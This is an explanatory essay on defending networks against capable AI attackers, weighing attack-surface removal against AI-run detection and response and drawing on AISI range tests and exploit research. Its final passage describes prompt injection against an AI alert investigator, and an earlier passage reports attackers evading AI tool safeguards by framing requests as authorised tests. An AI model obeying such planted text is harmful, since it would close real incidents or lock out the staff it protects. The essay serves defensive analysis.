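# Removing attack surface or detecting attacks with AI: which defends better against capable AI attackers

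## Two ways to defend a system, and the AI attackers they now face

Computer security means preventing people and programs from using a computer system in ways its owner has not allowed. A system's attack surface is everything in it that an attacker can reach and try to misuse, such as program code, network services, user accounts and physical ports. Defenders have two broad ways to protect a system. Structural reduction removes part of the attack surface by design, so that a kind of attack becomes impossible or has nothing to reach. Detection and response means watching the running system for signs of attack, then blocking, isolating or repairing whatever the attacker has affected.

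Most organisations do some of both. A new kind of attacker, the AI agent, has made the right balance between them an open question. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that let it act over many steps. During 2026 the best agents became able to work through a whole simulated company network without human help. Such an agent may belong to an outside criminal, or it may be one that an AI developer is running inside its own systems.

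### How an intrusion proceeds

Intruders rarely start on the machine they are after. They first get into another one, perhaps through a flaw in a web server or a password that an employee gave away. The account they gain can usually do little, so they look for higher privileges, typically an administrator's rights. They then spread from the first machine to others, which is called lateral movement, until they reach something worth stealing or damaging.

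In practice the chain is longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. TechInformed lists the stages of one such simulation in order: reconnaissance, web exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and, after several more specialised steps, the removal of data. Each stage mostly depends on the one before, so a defender who breaks the chain anywhere can stop the attack. Both kinds of defence can act at every stage.

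| Stage | Structural reduction | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Take the service off the internet, or rewrite it so that the flaw cannot occur | Spot a strange request or login and block it |
| Higher privileges | Keep administrators' passwords off ordinary machines | Notice an account using rights it has never used, and suspend it |
| Lateral movement | Divide the network into parts with no path between them | Notice a laptop contacting unfamiliar servers, and isolate it |
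| Theft or damage | Give the machines that hold the data no egress, meaning no path for outgoing traffic | Notice a large outgoing transfer and cut it off |

Structural reduction takes three forms. The most direct is to remove a component or connection, for example by uninstalling a program or closing a port. The most extreme version of this is an air gap, which leaves no network connection between a system and the outside world. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised IT teams on 1 December 2026 to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours.

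A defender who needs the component can sometimes remove a class of flaw from it instead. Memory safety is the standard example. It is a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not, and it rules out a large family of exploitable bugs at once. (Patching, by contrast, removes one known bug and leaves its undiscovered relatives where they were.)

Confinement assumes that some part of a system will be compromised and limits what an attacker can reach from there. It relies on an isolation boundary, which can be software, hardware or physical separation. One example is a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code or an AI agent. Confinement holds only as long as the hardware and software that enforce it, known as the trusted computing base, work correctly.

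Detection and response has four steps. Sensors record what happens on machines and networks, software turns some of those records into alerts, somebody decides which alerts are real (triage), and somebody acts on them, for instance by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. In *The Speed of Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier treats firewalls and similar products as sensors and argues that they are of little use unless trained people watch them around the clock. A large part of the present dispute is about whether AI can take over that watching.

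### Protection time, detection time, reaction time

One defence is a matter of design and the other mostly a matter of speed, which makes them awkward to compare. The security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered a common unit, time. A defence holds if

P > D + R

where P is the time the protection would hold the attacker off, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react and stop it.

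Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jeweller's window. The glass does not delay a hammer, so P is 0. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, so the robbers have 121 seconds, which he calls the exposure time, E = D + R. In his network example, he assumes a very good detector that recognises an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone then takes two minutes, that person needs five to get to a place where they can act, and the repair takes two. Exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and all but the 10 seconds is reaction.

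An example with invented numbers shows how the two defences enter the formula. Suppose an intruder with a foothold on an office laptop needs 10 hours to reach a company's research files and copy them. The company takes 2 hours to detect the intrusion and 4 more to shut it down, so the defence holds because 10 is greater than 6. If the intruder uses an AI agent that does the same work in 5 hours, it finishes copying the files an hour before the company can shut the intrusion down.

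The company can fix this by lowering D + R or by raising P. If it automates its monitoring and halves both D and R, their sum falls to 3 hours and the defence works again. Or it can add a barrier in front of the files that takes the agent another 3 hours to get past, which raises P to 8 hours. It could also disconnect the files from the office network entirely, and then P for that route has no limit.

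The words "for that route" matter a good deal. An attacker picks the way in, so the P that counts is the smallest one:

P = min(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

with one term for each route to the target. If a supplier's maintenance connection also leads to the research files and takes 5 hours to exploit, then cutting off the office network leaves P at 5. Structural reduction therefore pays off fully only when it reaches every route, or at least every route quicker than D + R. Faster detection helps on all the routes that the sensors cover, including routes nobody had thought of. But an attack that no sensor picks up has an unlimited D, and against that attack no speed of reaction helps.

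A faster attacker can defeat detection, but extra speed does not reopen a route that has been removed. If an attacker speeds up by a factor k, detection works only if P/k > D + R. In the example, the original defence fails once k reaches about 1.7, and the version with automated monitoring fails at about 3.3.

Schwartau favors detection. He argues that nobody can measure P for a network, because new flaws appear daily, complex systems fail in unpredictable ways, and people install good security mechanisms wrongly or switch them off and forget. He therefore sets P at 0 and works on the rest. He grants that an air gap would be perfect security, but says it "defeats the whole purpose of networks". In a piece for Times Higher Education, he concludes that faster detection and reaction let a defender rely less on protection that cannot be measured.

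This is a prudent way to keep accounts but a weak argument against structural measures. Setting P to 0 assumes that all of them are worthless, yet a removed connection is one of the few cases where P for a route can be known without measurement. The premise is also out of date, because a defender can now have an AI agent attack a copy of the network a dozen times and record how long each attempt takes. AISI did something close to this in November 2026.

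### What AI attackers can do in December 2026

Models improved quickly over the year. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in existing software, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. According to AISI, no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, are behind the leading models. In the simulation TechInformed describes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

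Attacks outside the laboratory are less exotic. Martin (2026) reported in late November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in such attacks since September. The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new, which suggests that the typical AI-assisted attacker in autumn 2026 was exploiting old, neglected ones faster.

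The strongest models can do more than that, and the best public evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path that the builders had left for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

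*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests (separately administered sets of Windows accounts and machines), for corporate use, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (software that looks for and blocks attacks on individual machines) runs automatically. The models began on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the research domain.

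OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) attributes the unfinished twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) leads with the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

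How the models got in arguably matters more than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at its launch. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level either by producing working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed) across many hardened critical systems, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers that its results support this rating, particularly on the novel attack criterion.

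AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the figures measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. The figures also leave many questions about both defences unanswered.

AISI's test measured almost nothing about detection and response. Endpoint protection was running and did not stop either Astra model, but the range had no security team, human or AI, to read or act on alerts. In Schwartau's terms, AISI measured P and left R without limit. Taken at face value, the results mean that a company with this network would have had to detect and expel GPT-6.2 Astra within 5 hours and 18 minutes, the time of its fastest run, to beat every run. The median was 15.4 hours. But a model that had to stay hidden might have worked more slowly, or been detected in the first hour. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber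 capability, provides weak evidence for this. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it averaged 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. This is only one set of short exercises, but the results suggest that skill at breaking in has recently grown faster than skill at going unnoticed.

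The test also provides limited evidence about structural defenses, because some of them were not working. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the edge. The runs therefore provide little evidence about how well the models can break in from outside, and AISI plans to test attacks that start outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The builders had also turned off Windows' virtualization-based security, which protects some login secrets even if the operating system is compromised, because it worked badly in the simulated set-up. Schwartau's complaint about misconfigured and disabled controls applies even to this network, which specialists had built and reviewed carefully.

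Even with both of those in place, Zero Energy would have been a well-configured Windows network, with its ordinary services still running and reachable from somewhere. The Astra models beat that kind of hardening. They did not face an air gap or a service with a whole class of flaw removed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against those Irregular counted as fully hardened. The two results are hard to compare because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the testers used different targets. AISI also did not try to find the limit of the models' ability. It describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that larger budgets, better tooling around the model or a human steering it could each improve the result.

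## The case for removing what attackers can reach

Advocates of structural reduction think defenders should rely on it as attackers improve, because they expect detection to fail first. Few of them want to switch monitoring off. In a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, argued for having less software in production that attackers can reach. According to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026), he told defenders not to go "exploit-for-detection" with attackers, because they will lose in "hand-to-hand combat".

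Weston's reason is economic. Flaws in the most important boundaries, such as encryption, login systems and the walls between programs, used to be rare and expensive to find, so most attackers went around them with phishing or stolen accounts. Weston said that the volume of vulnerabilities had grown ninefold since March. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), he argued that faster patching does not solve this because it is still a reaction, and attackers have no compliance rules or release processes to slow them down. He would rather use the productivity that engineers gain from AI for "changing the physics", by which he means moving code to memory-safe languages and using formal verification on the boundaries that matter most. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program's logic cannot fail in specified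 ways.

### Why a better attacker should hurt detection more

Under Schwartau's formula, extra speed does not help attackers reopen a route that defenders have removed. Extra skill or money does not help either.

A detector, by contrast, has to catch every attempt. If it catches 99% of intrusions, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 attempts, at least one is almost certain to get through. AI lets attackers make many attempts with little effort, and an attacker who fails can learn from the failure and change tactics. In an engineering post about containing its own AI agents, Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". It had found that users approved about 93% of their agents' permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

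If both of these points hold, growing AI capability erodes detection and leaves a removed path as it was.

The conclusion holds for paths that have actually been removed, but the arithmetic somewhat understates the value of detection. One intrusion usually takes many steps, and each step is another chance to notice it. A detector that catches each step with a probability of one half, independently, would miss a 12-step intrusion about once in 4,000 times. Repetition still helps an attacker who attempts many intrusions. The few measurements available do not show detection eroding faster, either. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion. The strongest evidence of erosion so far concerns ordinary hardening, which the Astra models overcame in every completed run of Zero Energy.

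### Attacks were fast before AI

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, recommends much the same measures as Weston, who thinks AI has changed the economics of attack. But Hutchins thinks AI has changed very little so far, and that defenders should have been removing attack surface all along. He wrote *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) in reply to vendors who claim that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

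Hutchins's evidence is the history of worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread through a flaw in file sharing to somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

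After gaining a first foothold, attackers still work mostly by hand to take control of the whole network. Hutchins describes one common method. When somebody logs in to a Windows machine remotely, Windows may keep a hash of their password in the memory of a process called LSASS. An intruder on that machine can copy the hash, and many systems accept it in place of the password. If the IT department has been using a powerful administrator account to fix employees' laptops, an intruder on one of those laptops can take over the network. Hutchins thinks a short script could automate most of this, and that attackers have not bothered because they already succeed often enough.

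He then argues that an AI monitoring product would mostly speed up the checking of alerts. Somebody would still have to declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out. If the repair takes 30 minutes and the average intruder moves on from the first machine in 29, the response would come too late even if checking were instant.

His own remedies take effect before any alert is raised. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps password hashes in a separate virtualised environment that an intruder cannot read even after taking over the operating system. "No amount of AI is going to outrun credentials not being accessible", he writes. LAPS, another Windows tool, replaces a shared local administrator password with a different one for each machine. Firewall rules can stop laptops from contacting each other, which they rarely need to do.

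Hutchins's list also includes an automatic response. He wants a credential-theft alert to disconnect the machine and lock the account before anyone reviews it, since such alerts are seldom false and a disconnected laptop is easy to reconnect. In Schwartau's terms, this cuts D + R to almost nothing, and nearly every endpoint product already includes the feature. Hutchins also expects an attacker who gets in with a zero-day to do something detectable afterwards. So he is arguing against relying on slow human or AI deliberation, and he keeps the security team as the last line of defence.

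The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts these remedies but criticizes how Hutchins reaches them. It objects that he treats the security company CrowdStrike's figures for how quickly intruders move as "solid numbers", but not its figure of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, although both come from the same data and press release. This criticism is only partly fair. Hutchins's main complaint about the 89% figure is that it does not show AI to be the *cause* of faster intrusions, and a person can accept both numbers and still doubt the causal link between them.

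Two of the blog's other objections are stronger. Hutchins's claim that few attackers use AI rests on what he has seen of criminals' systems, which nobody else can check. He also leaves out cases that count against the claim. In June the research group OALABS published the session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who had breached at least fourteen companies with commercial AI tools, by typing requests like "recon this" and presenting each job as an authorised test. After Hutchins wrote, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, which also makes it hard to defend calling them "extremely rare".

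His laboratory evidence has held up less well. He relied on AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April test in which the model took over a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and calculated that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. He thought the failures should have tempered the excitement, though AISI had called the same result a "step up over previous frontier models". By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating a much harder network every time at a median cost of $168.

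This weakens Hutchins's reassurance more than his advice, because he had also written that if attackers adopted capable AI at scale, "all bets are going to be off" for AI monitoring. It is less clear whether the basic defences he recommends would stop such an attacker. Zero Energy had some of them, including separate workstations for administrators, and was still compromised. But his favourite example, Credential Guard, was not tested, because the range's builders had switched off the virtualization-based security it depends on.

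AI agents also differ from the worms because they look for another way in when they find a port closed. SQL Slammer carried one exploit, so a patch or a closed port stopped it completely, however fast it spread. The history of worms is therefore good evidence that speed does not get an attacker through a closed path, but much weaker evidence that closing the familiar paths will be enough to stop an agent.

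### Searching for flaws and ruling them out

Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that an organisation cannot make software secure by using its own AI to look for the unfamiliar paths. He calls this practice "fighting fire with fire", where one model writes the code, another checks it and perhaps a third attacks it.

A large program can run in far more ways than anybody can explore, because inputs, timing, settings and errors all combine. The flaws most valuable to an attacker tend to be on rarely used paths, such as code that handles an unusual error or a race between two operations that goes wrong only under heavy load. The defender's AI has a fixed budget and must not break anything, so it tests only a sample of these paths. When it reports nothing, Livshits writes, "not found" often just means "not reached". An attacker with a stronger model, more hardware or a good hunch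 can search somewhere else. The code also has to withstand next year's models, which nobody can test it against today.

Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI finds and fixes 95 of them. If an attacker's search has a 30% chance of finding each of the remaining five, independently, the attacker has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of finding at least one and getting in. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the attacker will tend to miss whatever the defender missed. Livshits's argument is therefore strongest against attackers who are better equipped than the defender or who come later.

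He proposes putting hard rules into the code generation process so that certain flaws cannot appear. One rule could make the generator insert a bounds check at every array access, which prevents a program from writing past the end of a block of memory. Softer methods still let some flaws through. He cites prefix tuning, which steers a model towards secure code and raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, leaving about one in twelve insecure. He also doubts that proof tools will help much if they need a person to settle unclear cases, since people who let AI write their code tend to accept whatever it produces.

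This is a position paper without an experiment, and hard rules exclude only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to write a rule for. It covers flaws in code, so it does not show that a monitoring system would miss an intruder who exploits one. But it does undermine the idea that AI bug-hunting can replace structural reduction.

### Counting the paths

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tried to put the whole argument into mathematics. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) treats a system as a set of paths to a target, each with several layers of defence. If bₖ is the probability that an attacker gets past layer k, then

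P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers bₖ)

An attacker must get past every layer on a path but needs only one path, so adding layers lowers the chance of a breach and adding paths raises it. If each layer independently fails 10% of the time, an attack on a path with three layers succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 100 such paths, the probability of a breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

The formula is right if the paths and layers are independent. The paper acknowledges that they are not, since one stolen password can open many paths, and that its numbers are illustrations. In an example about a cloud database, it gives the product of 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.0001 as 10⁻⁹, but the correct value is 10⁻¹⁰. The error does not affect the example's result, because the attacker takes the other route, phishing a developer, which succeeds with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

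A bigger problem is that the formula does not by itself favour deleting paths over strengthening layers. The table below applies it to the 100-path example. The last column shows the result if attackers improve enough to make every layer three times as likely to fail.

| Defence | Breach probability | After attackers improve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 paths, layers fail 10% of the time | 9.5% | 94% |
| 100 paths, layers fail 5% of the time | 1.2% | 29% |
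| 10 paths, layers fail 10% of the time | 1.0% | 24% |
| No paths | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the strength of every layer helps about as much as deleting nine paths in ten, and both gains shrink badly when the attacker improves. Only the last row, where every path is removed, is unaffected. The claim that removal survives any increase in attacker capability therefore applies only to complete removal, at least for a given target. A company that deletes most of its paths greatly reduces its risk, but how much risk remains still depends on how good the attackers are.

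The Alliance offers three ways to shrink the problem:

- **Transfer** hands a system to an outside provider, such as a cloud company, which then maintains and patches it.
- **Reduction** retires systems altogether. The paper calls it the most underused option, held back by the fact that organisations add systems faster than they retire them.
- **Isolation** divides the network into zones with few connections between them. The paper considers it the most expensive option and the best in the long run.

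Transfer hardly belongs with the others, because the system still exists and attackers can still reach it, now alongside the provider's other customers. According to the paper itself, transfer relocates the problem. The effect of isolation is easier to calculate. A thousand machines that can all contact each other have about a million connections. If they are split into 20 zones of 50, with one controlled connection in each direction between every pair of zones, about 50,000 connections remain, a twentieth of the original number. Nearly all of these are inside the zones, so an intruder in the same zone as the target can reach it as easily as before.

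From consulting experience, the paper's author estimates that mature organisations using all three get down to 40–50% of their original attack surface. By the arithmetic above, halving the number of paths would roughly halve the risk, which is worthwhile but far from immunity. Which paths are removed matters more than how many, and the author notes that a 10% cut can be better than a 50% cut if it removes the routes to the most valuable systems. Although faster patching alone "just helps you lose more slowly", the Alliance includes faster repair alongside path deletion in its top priority.

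Most organisations cannot rewrite the software they buy, so official policy has concentrated on the companies that make it. "Secure by design" means the maker removes flaws and unsafe settings before sale, so customers have less to patch and configure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, including the NCSC, asked manufacturers for this in 2023. In 2024 the White House called for memory-safe languages. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, makes limiting the attack surface a legal requirement for digital products. These measures all predate AI agents that could take over a network. According to Constantin, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with the more general advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

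### Slowing an attacker and blocking one

Many protections that defenders think of as structural only make an attack tedious. In Anthropic's technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues distinguish mitigations that work through "friction" from those that impose "hard barriers". They expect friction to lose much of its value because a language model does not get bored and many copies can work at once.

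This lesson comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A single flaw there often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or write to a piece of memory. The post reports nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview found two, three or four flaws and chained them together to gain full control of the machine. Starting from flaws that were already public, it built one working exploit in half a day for under $1,000 and a harder one in less than a day for under $2,000. It also found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, which the post credits to the kernel's layered defences.

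The post's examples of hard barriers are odd. They include KASLR, which places the kernel at a random location in memory so that an attacker does not know where to write, and W^X, which prevents memory from being both writable and executable at once. Yet the post describes Mythos Preview getting past KASLR by using a second flaw to read the location. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit also reuses code already in the kernel, which is the standard way around W^X. KASLR is therefore a barrier only to an attacker who can write to memory but not read it, and adds only friction for one who can do both.

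A more useful test might be whether more attempts would help the attacker. If an attacker with a thousand more tries, or one more flaw to exploit, would probably get through, the defense is friction, and its value falls as AI improves. More tries achieve nothing if the service has been removed. In the Alliance's formula, friction is a small b, while removal takes the path out of the product. By this standard, much of what companies buy as hardening is friction, including most of what Zero Energy had.

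### Whether the path is really gone

The argument so far assumes that the paths a defender believes are closed really are closed. The Alliance's paper acknowledges that this assumption often fails. An administrator can block the network route to a database but leave an account permission that gives access to the same data, and a forgotten exception can reopen a route months after somebody closed it. The paper recommends continuously testing whether closed paths are still closed.

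Carlini and colleagues describe a similar case in FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code, they might have judged a flaw in its file-sharing server to be harmless, because the kernel has a protection against that kind of overflow. But the compiler setting in use protected only functions containing a certain type of data, and the vulnerable function contained a different type. The flaw was 17 years old, and Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that gave anyone on the internet full control of the server.

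Memory-safe languages have a similar problem, because programmers can switch off the safety guarantee where code must handle raw memory. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in code of this kind, in a memory-safe program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, though it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports such bugs even in the standard libraries of Rust, the best-known memory-safe systems language. If flaws in boundaries are no longer rare, as Weston's ninefold rise suggests, that is a reason to distrust the boundaries as well as detection. To limit the damage its agents can do, Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containing them than into supervising them, but it reports that many of the most surprising security failures happened in the containment.

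A path that a defender wrongly believes is closed can be worse than one known to be open, because nobody is likely to be watching it. Defenders can now check for such paths at little expense by sending an AI agent to look for a way through. But Livshits's warning applies to this search too, and an agent that finds no route may have missed one. Defenders can be most confident in removals they can confirm without searching, such as an unplugged cable, an uninstalled program or a proof whose assumptions somebody has checked against the real machine.

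## The case for detecting and answering attacks with AI

An organisation can disconnect some machines and uninstall some programs, but it still has to receive email, serve customers and let staff log in from home. Supporters of detection argue that the systems that stay connected will always have some undiscovered flaw, so they expect intruders to get in and try to catch them before they steal or damage anything.

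Security people call this attitude "assume breach". The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) defines it as working on "the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". The NSA's reasons were that cloud services and remote staff had left networks without a clear edge to guard, and that attackers were regularly getting through the edges that remained. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) adds that absolute security is "neither achievable nor economically sustainable".

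The assumption alone does not favour detection. The NSA starts from the same premise and recommends constant monitoring, but also two structural measures, dividing the network and giving each account as few rights as possible. The argument for detection also depends on how exposed intruders are once they are inside.

### What an intruder has to do unseen

A common saying holds that attackers need to be right only once. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, turned this around. The defender needs to notice only "one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start a response, and the more machines an intruder touches, the more likely it is that someone notices. David Bianco, a researcher at Cisco, makes the same argument for AI attackers. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, he points out that after getting in, attackers still have to explore, secure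 their foothold and move laterally "without triggering a single alert". (Cisco owns Splunk, which published the piece and sells detection products.)

ExtraHop, which also sells detection products, claims that detecting one action is enough "to prevent real damage". Bejtlich claimed only that it is enough to begin a response, and the difference matters a lot against a fast attacker.

The earlier example of a 12-step intrusion, with an even chance of an alert at each step, left out time. Suppose each step takes an hour and any alert comes as the step ends. If the defenders need three and a half hours to confirm an alert and shut the intruder out, only alerts from the first eight steps come in time. The intruder gets through those eight steps without an alert about once in 256 attempts. Now suppose an AI agent does each step in 20 minutes. Only the first step's alert comes in time, so the intruder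 succeeds half the time. If the defenders automate their response and cut it to 10 minutes, alerts from the first 11 steps come in time, and the intruder succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts.

This is the core of the case for AI in defence: an alert helps only a defender who can act on it in time.

These sums are valid only if each step has an independent chance of exposing the intruder. An intruder with a valid administrator's account, on machines without sensors, may go unseen at every step. Bejtlich says that detection depends on visibility, which security teams often cannot guarantee because other departments own the machines. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he admits that shorter stays and smaller thefts are harder to detect, but he considers both good for the defence. That view was reasonable when a short stay meant little harm, but it is less reassuring now that GPT-6.2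 Astra has taken over a hardened test network in just over five hours.

Defenders have the advantage of controlling the network, so they can choose where to put sensors and plant decoys, such as a fake server (a honeypot) or a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco expects decoys to work better against AI agents than against people, because agents search thoroughly and lack the instinct to suspect something that looks too easy. This is plausible, but he cites no test of it, and an attacker can warn an agent about decoys. He also concedes that agents can explore a network with little effort, which reduces the defender's advantage of knowing it better.

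Bianco's claim that exposure is permanent is harder to accept. He argues that once defenders identify a technique, they can share its fingerprint and block it everywhere. But the Astra models built and repaired their own tools during their runs, so a similar attacker may not need to reuse a tool.

### From a record to a response

Until recently, this approach needed more analysts than most organisations could hire. *Big Security Bet #1*, from the file-storage company Box, describes the usual routine in a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. When an alert fires, an analyst searches several sets of logs, passes the case on if it looks serious, and turns to the next item in a growing queue. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security systems, says in Defence Connect's *Cyber loyal wingmen* that AI lets 15 people run its own centre, which covers 23,000 users.

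An AI-run operation follows the same routine, but software does most of the work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described its main parts in guidance published in May. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber centres as co-authors.

Detection begins with records. Machines log which programs start, network equipment logs connections, and login servers log who signed in and from where. These records must be stored where an intruder cannot edit them.

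Software then groups related events into incidents. For example, an employee's account might sign in from an unfamiliar device at 2:00 a.m. Four minutes later, her laptop runs a tool that administrators use, and at 2:09 the laptop contacts a file server it has never contacted before. Each event could be innocent, but the software groups them because they involve the same person within nine minutes. Li and Zhu would also have the system keep a long-term memory of events, so that it can connect the login with somebody probing the network weeks earlier.

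Next, a language model investigates. Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigators, lists in *Anthropic's Claude-Powered SOC* what Anthropic's security team gives its model for one case: the alert, the rule that triggered it, the relevant data sources and guidance on how to investigate. The model can also call security tools and consult a store of past knowledge. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that Jackie Bow, of its detection platform team, had long wanted tools that could use staff chats and internal documents as well as logs. In the example, the model could check whether IT had announced maintenance for that night or whether the employee was travelling.

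If the intrusion looks real, the system has to choose a response. Disconnecting the laptop limits the damage but alerts the intruder. Li and Zhu describe the alternative of letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment to learn what they want. This is risky against an agent that may finish its attack within hours.

The last decision is whether a person has to approve the response. The Australian Signals Directorate would limit automatic actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Applied to four possible responses, its rule gives roughly this result:

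| Response | Cost if the alert was false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | One person cannot work for a while | The system |
| Suspend one ordinary account | One person cannot log in | The system |
| Cut off the payment server | Customers cannot pay | A person |
| Restore a database from last night's backup | A day's records may be lost | A person |

The same guidance calls for human approval of any "state-changing" action, which, taken literally, would include disconnecting the laptop. The two rules are consistent only if people can give that approval in advance.

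How much to leave to the system is still in dispute. Bianco wants people to supervise and overrule automatic responses rather than approve each one. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, a product page, promises "human control on every decision". If that means approving every action, the response can be no faster than the person on duty, and Anthropic's experience with permission requests suggests that people soon approve most of what they see. According to CPO Magazine, a British plan for AI-run national cyber defence will probably start with finding flaws and threats, and automated response is a much longer-term goal.

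### Responses that an attacker can provoke

Caution about automatic responses is reasonable, because a mistaken one can cause the kind of damage an attacker would. A Splunk-sponsored article in VentureBeat notes that it can take down production systems, while an attacker whose exploit fails can try again.

An attacker can also cause such mistakes deliberately. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends automated account lockouts and password resets so that organisations can deal with stolen credentials within minutes. If a company locks any account after five wrong passwords, an attacker who has the usernames of its 2,000 employees can lock out all of them, including the security team, with 10,000 wrong guesses. An attacker who can forge connections, as the Astra models did on AISI's range, might make the payment server look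 compromised and get the defence to cut it off.

Defenders can reduce this risk by blocking the guessing device rather than the account, keeping a few emergency accounts outside the automatic system, and capping how many actions the system may take in an hour. But an attacker can use up the cap with noisy false attacks and then start the real one, which defenders will have to answer at human speed.

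Attackers can also target the AI investigator, because it reads emails, file names and log entries, and an intruder can write some of these. In an attack called prompt injection, the intruder places text in this material to make the AI follow their instructions. They might write in a file that the activity on a laptop is an authorised security test. If the investigator accepts this and closes the case, nobody may look again. If the investigator can also suspend accounts, an attacker who controls it could lock out employees across the company.

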